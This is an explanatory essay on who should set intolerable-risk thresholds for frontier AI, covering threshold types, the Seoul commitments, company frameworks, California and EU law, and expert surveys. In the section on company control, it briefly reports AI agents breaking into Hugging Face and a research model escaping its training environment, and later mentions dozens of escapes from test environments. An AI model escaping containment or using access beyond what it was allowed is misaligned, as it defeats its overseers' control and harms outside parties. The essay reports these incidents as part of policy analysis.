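# Who Should Decide How Much AI Risk Is Intolerable

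## What a threshold for intolerable AI risk is and what goes into setting one

An intolerable-risk threshold is a limit that a company or government sets in advance on the danger it will accept from an AI model. When a model reaches the limit, the developer must add safeguards, hold back the release or stop the work. The idea applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It has precedents in aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have used numerical limits on accidents for decades. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have written thresholds into their safety frameworks, which are their published policies for identifying, limiting and responding to severe risks from their models. The companies mostly choose those thresholds themselves.

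In this field, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death both average 0.001 deaths, though people may feel quite differently about them. A risk is intolerable when someone judges it too great to accept, so that development or deployment must stop or change. Much of the dispute over thresholds is about who should make that judgement.

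### Limits on risk, on capability and on computing power

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish several easily confused kinds of limit. A risk threshold states the limit directly, as a probability and severity of harm. For example, it might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold states the limit as something a model can do, such as giving working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and usually names the safeguards the developer needs once the model can do it. In 2023, OpenAI used the name "risk thresholds" for what were really capability thresholds. A compute threshold states the limit as the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes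 that general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Measures that track harm more closely are harder to obtain. Anyone with the training records can count the operations used to train a model, but that count is a poor guide to danger. Testers can examine capabilities, but the harm also depends on how many malicious people want to use the model and how well society has prepared. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look, capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

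For that last step, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is too much. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from an AI model's capabilities to the harm. In one such pathway, someone gets instructions for a pathogen, acquires it, produces it in quantity, and releases it. Finally, the analysts look for the level of capability at which the risk along those pathways would exceed the limit, and that level becomes the trigger.

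Companies have tended to skip the start of this procedure. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and rarely how likely it was to do so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same. A capability threshold chosen this way still implies a view of how much risk is acceptable, but because nobody has written that view down, outsiders have nothing definite to dispute.

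A red line is stricter than an ordinary capability threshold because it rules out a capability or use regardless of the safeguards in place. Risk tolerance is how much risk a decision-maker is willing to accept. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term for the limit itself, but it helps to separate the two because tolerance is a value judgement and a threshold is a line based partly on that judgement. The safety margin is the gap between the threshold and the point the decision-maker wants to avoid reaching.

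### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit, where companies and governments made separate promises about thresholds. The UK government announced that 16 companies, among them OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. More organisations signed later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

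A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, reproduces the wording. The companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model. They were to define the thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". That clause names no trusted actors other than home governments, meaning those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters, and "as appropriate" gives companies considerable discretion. Under a later paragraph, companies are to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework, so a company that consulted none of them could comply by saying so.

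Governments made their promise on 22 May, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 nations and an EU representative planned to "collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia" to identify thresholds, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. China attended the ministerial session but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

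The two texts differ more than later summaries suggest. The phrase "trusted actors" occurs only in the companies' commitments, and the ministers wrote of "severe" risk, never "intolerable" risk. A severe risk is a large one, and a society may accept large risks in return for something it wants, so a list of severe risks would not settle which ones to refuse.

### The Berkeley report

In February 2025 five researchers published an attempt to fill in the Seoul promise through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety and human rights, of inequality or economic loss, or of an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, from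 a system's failure, from a chain of events that nobody intended, or from several failures at once or in sequence. They apply the definition to eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber attacks
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity, including sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent
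- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

The team's first draft of the list, released after a roundtable in Berkeley in November 2024, covered only malicious use of a model's capabilities, which is also the focus of most company frameworks. Comments on the draft, a second workshop in December and a new draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI changed their minds. They came to think the most probable harms, such as large-scale discrimination or automation that widens existing inequalities, would build up gradually as AI systems took over work in critical fields. They also worried that thresholds for advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities would draw attention away from existing hazards and let developers avoid answering for them.

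Widening the list adds harms that are harder to test for. Testers can check whether a model helps with a nerve agent, but it is much less clear what test would show that a model had passed an intolerable level of discrimination, since the harm depends on who deploys the model, for what purpose and on how many people. Ziosi and colleagues cite some researchers who propose thresholds for such harms and others who doubt that these harms can be expressed in the terms of risk management at all. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, while developing measures for the rest.

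The definition contains no quantities, and reasonable people can disagree about what counts as "severe" or "unwelcome." Raman and colleagues do not claim to have settled this. They offer provisional thresholds, such as a model being "substantially more useful" than the internet or technical manuals for malicious CBRN work, but leave others to decide how much risk to tolerate. They recommend that this group include people whose expertise is outside AI.

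### Five decisions inside one threshold

Anyone who sets a threshold has to settle at least five questions, whether or not they notice. Evidence can settle only some of them.

| Decision | Kind of question | What evidence can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Value | Which harms a model can cause | Which of them the developer must answer for |
| How to scale severity | Mixed | Numbers of deaths, injuries and losses | How to compare a death with a lost right or a lost job |
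| How probable the harm is | Fact | The chance with and without the model | Little, once everyone accepts the same baseline |
| How much to tolerate | Value | What people accept elsewhere | Whether to accept as much here |
| How large a safety margin to keep | Mixed | How far estimates and safeguards fail | Whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse |

Researchers who agree about the technology can still disagree about which harms a threshold should cover. Koessler and colleagues describe, as an example of a workable rule, a threshold that covers only harm coming directly from an AI system's development or use. It would include injury to users and attacks by criminals, but not the losses of workers displaced by AI. Raman and colleagues include socioeconomic disruption in their list of harms. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because it is about what a developer should be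 responsible for.

The choice also affects how high the threshold is set. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch separately for debris, toxic release and blast, at 30 in a million each. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is about the same as the old total of 90 in a million, though it looks more lenient. The time period matters too. A threshold for harm within twelve months would suit a company's business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to make.

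Assessing severity is partly a matter of measurement. Raman and colleagues recommend graded scales, with one band for up to 10 deaths, another for 11 to 100, and so on, and comparable bands for property and economic damage. Somebody must still decide what to measure, and Raman and colleagues point out that people may tolerate quite different amounts of risk depending on whether the scale counts lives lost or quality of life. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be a catastrophe in a poor one.

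Probability is the most factual of the five and currently the least well known. Koessler and colleagues say it is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood, and the relevant information is scattered. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have outside assessors each estimate a single step of an attack, so that no one person controls the final figure.

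The choice of baseline for measuring risk can hide a value judgement. For a danger that existed before AI, it usually makes sense to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds. Koessler and colleagues insist on stating it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If every company uses its rivals' latest release as the baseline, each new model adds only a little risk while the total keeps rising. Raman and colleagues object most strongly to this practice for models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can be downloaded, since no one can withdraw such a model afterwards.

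### How much to tolerate

Suppose Agency A and Agency B agree that a new model would raise the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The added chance of 2 in 10,000, multiplied by 1,000 deaths, is 0.2 expected deaths a year. Agency A tolerates up to one extra expected death a year, so it accepts the model. Agency B forbids any added chance of such an event above 1 in 100,000. The model's added chance is 20 times that limit, so Agency B rejects it.

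The agencies already agree on the facts, so more testing would not settle their disagreement. Agency A treats a thousand deaths at once as no worse than a thousand deaths scattered over time, while Agency B gives extra weight to catastrophe. For an event of this size, Agency A's rule permits a hundred times as much added risk as Agency B's. Both attitudes are coherent. An expert on pathogens or software could correct either agency's estimate of the probability but would have no special authority over how much risk the agency should tolerate.

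Regulators have set thresholds in various ways. Some look at the risks people take in ordinary life, such as driving, and some try to weigh costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. They regard weighing harms against benefits as the central question, and would permit a looser threshold where the benefits are larger. Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, though they do want regulators to weigh benefits against substantial risks that fall short of intolerable. The two groups still disagree about whether benefits may help decide where "intolerable" begins.

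The best-known threshold comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises that any failure condition likely to destroy an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour or less. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to the 1960s, when British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one in ten million per flight-hour for all such faults together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target by a hundred. The resulting limit therefore applies to each failure condition rather than to crashes as a whole,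 and it rests on rough estimates. The FAA also warns that meeting the number is not enough. No single failure may be allowed to cause a catastrophe, and a calculation cannot rule out a failure that experience indicates can happen.

British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further step is grossly disproportionate to the gain. The figures come from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) keeps them in its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). They guide inspectors but have no legal status of their own. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, ONR adds a separate, stricter limit of 1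 in 100,000 a year, an approach similar to Agency B's. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the public could comment on the draft until 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026.

In both industries, government agencies have the authority to set these limits, which is usual in safety-critical fields, as Özcan notes in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. At the 2025 summit in France, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked specialists from AI, aviation and nuclear power about applying such numerical limits to AI. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports their doubts: frontier models keep changing, there is little record of past incidents, and a general-purpose system can do harm in too many ways to list. Some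 replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. The Concorde calculation partly supports that reply, since rough figures were good enough to start with. But Concorde's regulators could begin from an estimate of how often airliners crashed, and frontier AI has no equivalent.

Another problem is that the number of people exposed varies. A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 for each person near a nuclear plant means very few expected deaths. The same risk from an AI model that could affect anyone on Earth would mean about 8,000 expected deaths a year.

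There is no single standard to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. In it, British authorities deemed a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities set the limit for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Part of the gap may reflect what each limit covers. The rest is a difference in tolerance, and participants at the session in France cautioned that expressing a limit as a precise probability can hide how much of it is a value judgement.

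### How large a margin to keep

Thresholds need a safety margin because estimates are uncertain and safeguards fail. Raman and colleagues judged in early 2025 that users could bypass virtually all the protections on AI models, or remove them by further training, and concluded that some thresholds should be set without counting on safeguards. They suggest setting the threshold for dangerous weapons knowledge about halfway to a human expert's level, especially if the developer plans to release the model's weights. Self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, could be a red line, and they would set the threshold several steps before it.

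A wide margin delays or blocks models that would have done no harm. If the threshold is so low that any detectable change crosses it, developers also have a reason not to look for changes. Raman and colleagues want small increases in capability to prompt closer study without counting as intolerable.

Changing the margin can reverse a decision even when tolerance stays the same. Raman and colleagues distinguish between comparing the threshold with the average estimate of added risk and with the upper end of the plausible range. Agency A accepted the model because the best estimate was 0.2 expected deaths a year. If the added chance could plausibly be as high as 12 in 10,000, the upper end would be 1.2 expected deaths a year, and Agency A would refuse the model too under the more cautious test.

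## Should companies, governments or joint panels set the threshold?

Companies now set almost all thresholds for frontier AI themselves, and their published frameworks rarely show that anyone else took part. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 developers' frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They drew 65 criteria from practice in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them among four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard).

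The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best performer on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a good deal by adopting practices that other companies already use.

These scores need careful interpretation. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and the researchers thought low scores were natural in such a young field. They read only the frameworks, so the scores can underrate a careful company that publishes little or overrate one that breaks its promises. SaferAI also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third.

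No company documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept, and almost all scored 0% on seeking outside guidance about it. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and information shared through industry forums. Some companies described the harm they want to avoid. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI named thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None gave the probability at which such a harm would become unacceptable. Estimating that probability may require methods that don't exist yet, but a company can already ask outsiders how much risk they would accept and record whom it asked.

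Executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, although a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide and share their decisions with the board and a separate trust.

Companies can also change their thresholds on their own. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version that August. Between the two versions, it released Grok 4, whose cyber test results exceeded the draft thresholds. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework dropped a numerical example of how much AI would have to speed up AI research to cross a threshold. It also newly allowed the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.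 Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic did publish its reasons when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. (Its score of 34% is for the previous version.) Outsiders could dispute those reasons but had no say in the change.

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra model in 2026 are a good example of company control under pressure, because OpenAI had written the risk threshold, tested the model against it and decided what response was enough. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra, then its next model, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber attacks in the company's own framework. OpenAI's agents had also recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported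 that the company paused frontier training work and moved resources to safety. By 11 September, OpenAI had launched Astra.

A second pause followed within days. On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain frontier training runs. By November its frontier training ran without live internet access and a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI took these substantial precautions without waiting for an order, but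 it also decided for itself that they were good enough to restart.

### What the law leaves to companies

In the EU, a developer whose model poses systemic risk can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from many outside groups. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk that meets specified criteria. They must also define and justify the level of risk they consider acceptable, but the Code lets them choose that level. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the Commission some leverage over a company that sets a weak threshold.

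California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has a similar division of labour. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law partly settles the question of severity by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not state how likely such an incident must be before a company has to stop.

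*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The law lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for better laws later. New York and Illinois have since passed laws built on the same elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An inspector under such a law can establish whether a company has told the truth about a risk and kept to its own limit, but not whether that limit was too lenient.

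In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of them law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave companies the most discretion because it would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. The power to approve or block releases would give the government the final decision on each model. If no statute stated how much risk was too much, an official would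 have to judge that case by case.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a press release from the Governor of California dated 18 November 2026, presents recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Under the proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Four outside experts advised on them, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. The recommendations are not yet law, and a baseline standard could turn out to cover only testing and reporting, in which case companies would still choose how much risk to tolerate.

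### The argument against company control

The case for taking the final decision away from companies rests on four premises:

1. Setting a threshold involves a value judgement about how much harm to tolerate.
2. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.
3. The company profits from going ahead.
4. Whoever profits from a risk should not have the final say over how much of it other people bear.

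If all four hold, companies should not have the final say. They could still supply evidence, propose thresholds and argue for them.

Agencies A and B illustrated the first premise, because they agreed about the facts and still reached opposite decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a judgement of this kind in October 2026 when explaining why OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. In his view, the world should tolerate "some bad things happening" in exchange for what AI offers, including the agency it gives people. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Most societies accept some deaths in return for cars and medicines, so Altman's view is not outlandish. But expertise in building language models gives him no special standing to decide which bad things other people should put up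 with.

The second premise needs a small qualification, because a disaster could ruin the company that caused it, and outsiders also share in the benefits of AI. Still, most of the people who would die in an epidemic or lose their savings in a cyber attack are not staff or shareholders, and may never have used the product. Hugging Face, for example, was an outsider that did not choose how OpenAI ran its tests.

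The profit motive also gives a company reason to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy it. But a company that waits loses customers to a competitor within months, while the catastrophe may never happen. A pause shared with rival companies would reduce that loss. Altman discussed a voluntary one in September 2026, but agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

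The fourth premise is a familiar principle. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of whether their products are safe. Newman and colleagues, who also wrote the Berkeley report, contrast this with Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in 2025. Google reported that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyber attacks. Google had chosen the threshold itself, and it alone would decide whether the model had crossed that threshold and what to do next.

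Defenders of company control can reply that the companies know most about their models. This is true, and it is why California gave them so much freedom. An outsider who misunderstands a model may set a threshold that misses the danger or blocks something harmless. The argument is strongest for the factual parts of a threshold, such as estimating what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. It is much weaker for risk tolerance, because the companies' knowledge gives them no advantage there and, on SaferAI's evidence, they have documented no process for setting it. Outsiders can also learn what the companies know, since a regulator can require them to disclose test results and independent testers can repeat the tests if they have enough access.

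Companies can also act faster than governments. OpenAI could stop its training in September 2026 without waiting for a court or a legislature, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. In an emergency, the people running the system have to be able to act first, but they can do so under a threshold that someone else set in advance, just as a nuclear operator shuts down a reactor under rules it did not write. Keeping the threshold up to date is harder, because a limit that Congress set one year might describe models that nobody uses by the next. An agency with power to revise the details could move faster than Congress, though probably not as fast as a company. But companies can also loosen a threshold quickly, as xAI did.

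The last reply is that companies are liable for the harm they cause, so they already have reason to weigh it properly. That would be true if they expected to pay for all of it. Someone would first have to trace the harm to a particular model, which may be difficult when an attacker has used several tools. The company would also need enough money. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, a hundred-thousandth of $100 billion. That fine is for breaching a framework, and victims may also be able to sue for damages, but damages cannot undo deaths. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that after lobbying by technology companies, legislators weakened SB 53 and gave up provisions on liability. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions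 against third parties, which would make this reply more convincing.

Companies might do better by setting thresholds together, because no single company would then lose customers by being careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. It is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin notes that FINRA answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, while the new body answers to no equivalent regulator. The new body could therefore reduce competitive pressure but leave the decision with organisations that all profit from going ahead.

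### The argument for government control

Governments have grounds for setting the threshold that companies lack. In a democracy, voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, courts can review its decisions, and its laws apply to every company. A government can also weigh the danger from AI against other public interests, such as health, employment and defence. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. These polls are good evidence that people want someone besides the companies to be involved, but it is less clear that they would trust any particular government to set the threshold.

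Governments often have limited technical capacity. SB 53 relies on companies partly for this reason, and Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. People with the right skills are scarce, and companies compete for them. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic, another had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI. An agency that cannot check a company's figures may end up adopting them, which is one way capture can happen, where a company steers a public decision meant to restrain it.

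Governments can reduce this weakness with money and access. California has passed one law that creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. More importantly, a government needs less technical skill to decide how many deaths to risk than to predict how many a model might cause. It could set its risk limit in law and pay for outside help with the estimates. But the estimates may become so uncertain that whoever produces them effectively makes the decision.

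Governments also reverse their decisions. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the government, and his successor rescinded the order. California has changed its position under the same governor. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, passed without the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down fully, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two years after the veto, following dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments, Newsom's administration was recommending emergency shutdown powers. Such changes make it harder for companies to plan several years ahead. But a government that never changed its threshold after new evidence would be worse, and public reversals leave a record that voters can judge.

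The most serious objection to letting governments set the threshold is that they have their own interest in AI. A government may want the economic growth, military advantages or prestige of having the leading companies, and may treat a cautious threshold as an obstacle. In September 2026 President Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. Later that month their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves, and the next morning the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. Austin quotes an official at the commission as saying that the country must "win this SI race absolutely". Austin is writing as a critic, but the quoted statements are hard to reconcile with a government that would set the threshold impartially.

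The fourth premise of the argument against companies also applies to some governments. If nobody should decide how much risk others bear while profiting from it, a president who has staked a policy on winning an AI race is badly placed to make that decision alone. This is a stronger objection to decisions made by threat or private agreement than to government control itself. A legislature could debate in public how much risk is tolerable, then have an agency with its own staff and some protection from dismissal apply that limit. The agency would still answer to one country's voters, even though a pathogen designed with an American model could kill people anywhere.

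### What experts prefer

One response to these weaknesses on both sides is to have several groups decide together. The best evidence on what specialists think of this comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. They invited 379 people to take part in September and October 2024, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 (43.8%) took part. Participants rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. Between 126 and 128 people answered each statement about who should set thresholds.

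| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set the threshold scored lowest in the survey. Respondents were also unenthusiastic about governments setting it alone, but objected far less. The questionnaire described the arrangement between governments and companies as one where governments might set outer bounds and companies the individual thresholds. Several current laws and proposals go roughly in this direction. A mean close to zero could reflect either a split between supporters and opponents or many respondents with no strong view.

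A stakeholder panel, in the survey's wording, might include governments, AI companies, academics, civil society, affected parties and others. The preference for such a panel fits with the respondents' worries. Their agreement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score of all 98 statements. The statement that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold scored 1.44.

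The researchers asked separately who should have input, regardless of who makes the decision. Academic and research institutions scored highest at 1.43, followed by civil society organisations at 1.28, intergovernmental organisations at 1.19, AI companies at 1.12, the people most affected by the risks at 1.04 and the general public at 0.66. All the scores are positive, so respondents wanted some input from every group, but they ranked the people most affected below AI companies. Some worried that the public, including those most at risk, lacked the technical knowledge to contribute much of use.

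Private-sector respondents agreed less strongly than others that companies should notify an independent public body after crossing a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). They were roughly neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which other respondents supported (-0.08 against 0.70), and leaned slightly against using computing power to pick out models for closer scrutiny, which others favoured (-0.17 against 0.79). None of the differences that Schuett and colleagues highlight concerns who should set thresholds. The sectors may agree about panels, but only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, too few to reveal a modest difference.

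Alongside the survey, the OECD ran a public consultation from July to October 2024, in which 45 participants answered open questions on its website. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way of setting thresholds, and eight stressed consulting the public. The researchers report that participants wanted a range of groups involved, partly to avoid capture. Two thought companies should be responsible for assessing their own systems, under formal rules of accountability. The consultation did not reach much of the public. Participants had to find the page and log in, and they included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and several specialists in thresholds. The question about setting thresholds asked what "governments or companies" could do, so it did not invite people to propose anyone else.

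### Why agreement among experts is not enough

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, not authoritative. The sample was small and came largely from a network that advises governments. Of those who gave their location, 31% lived in the United States, 16% in Britain and 14% in France. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and a few respondents objected to the survey's assumptions. The survey also predates the incidents and political conflicts of 2026, which may have changed people's minds about companies, governments or both.

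The survey's wording probably increased support for joint panels. Respondents rated each option separately and did not have to choose between them. It is easy to agree that a panel with everyone on it should decide, especially when the statement doesn't say who would choose the members, whether the companies could veto a result or what would happen if the members never agreed. A panel with a company majority and one with no company votes would both fit the description. Some respondents who rejected government control might have accepted an independent regulator, separate from ministers, but the survey did not offer that option.

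A second survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 specialists in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure and discrimination to judge 27 measures. Under one measure, a third party such as a regulator or standards body, rather than the companies, would set intolerable-risk thresholds, and companies would be prepared to halt development or deployment at once if a model crossed them. Depending on the type of risk, between 51% and 78% of the specialists agreed that this would effectively reduce it, and 97% thought it technically feasible. The researchers chose it as one of eight priority measures, though agreement on effectiveness was higher for incident reporting, at 70% to 91%.

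The survey supports third-party thresholds less directly than it appears to. The researchers told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Critics of government control doubt that these conditions would hold. The measure also combined an outside body to set the limit with a halt when a model crossed it, so some respondents may have been endorsing mainly the halt. Only 76 of the 303 specialists invited took part. Industry made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of those who replied, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the result may lean towards the views of people who worry more about AI.

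Even a larger and better-balanced survey of specialists would not show whether an arrangement is legitimate. If specialists agree on which arrangement they expect to work, that is a reason to try it, but legitimacy depends on whether the people who have to live with a decision have good reason to accept the decision-maker's authority. If nine surgeons in ten thought that a committee of surgeons should choose how much risk patients run, the patients would still be entitled to object. They might accept the committee if they could vote on it, see its reasons or appeal against its decisions, but surveying more surgeons would not provide any of these. Like the surgeons, the survey's respondents were people whom a panel might well invite to join, and they gave academics the highest score for input and the public the lowest. That does not show bias, since academics may have the most to contribute,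 but it is a reason not to treat the ranking as neutral.

Survey respondents also strongly agreed, with a mean of 1.46, that government authorities should be able to enforce the measures companies must take once they exceed a threshold. A joint panel can't fine a company or halt a release unless a government gives it that power or turns its recommendations into law. Even if it preferred a panel, a government would still have to decide who sits on it, how its members vote and whether ministers can overrule them.

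## Experts, stakeholders, affected communities and the public

A government that wanted a joint panel would first have to choose its members, and four kinds of people could ask for a seat. Experts could ask because of what they know. A grid engineer's estimate of how long a blackout would last is useful even if the blackout wouldn't affect her. Stakeholders have an interest in the decision, whether or not it could harm them. They include the company that wants to release a model, its rivals, its investors and a hospital that hopes to buy the product. Affected communities would bear the harm if the decision proved wrong. Members of the public can claim a say as citizens, because governments act in their name.

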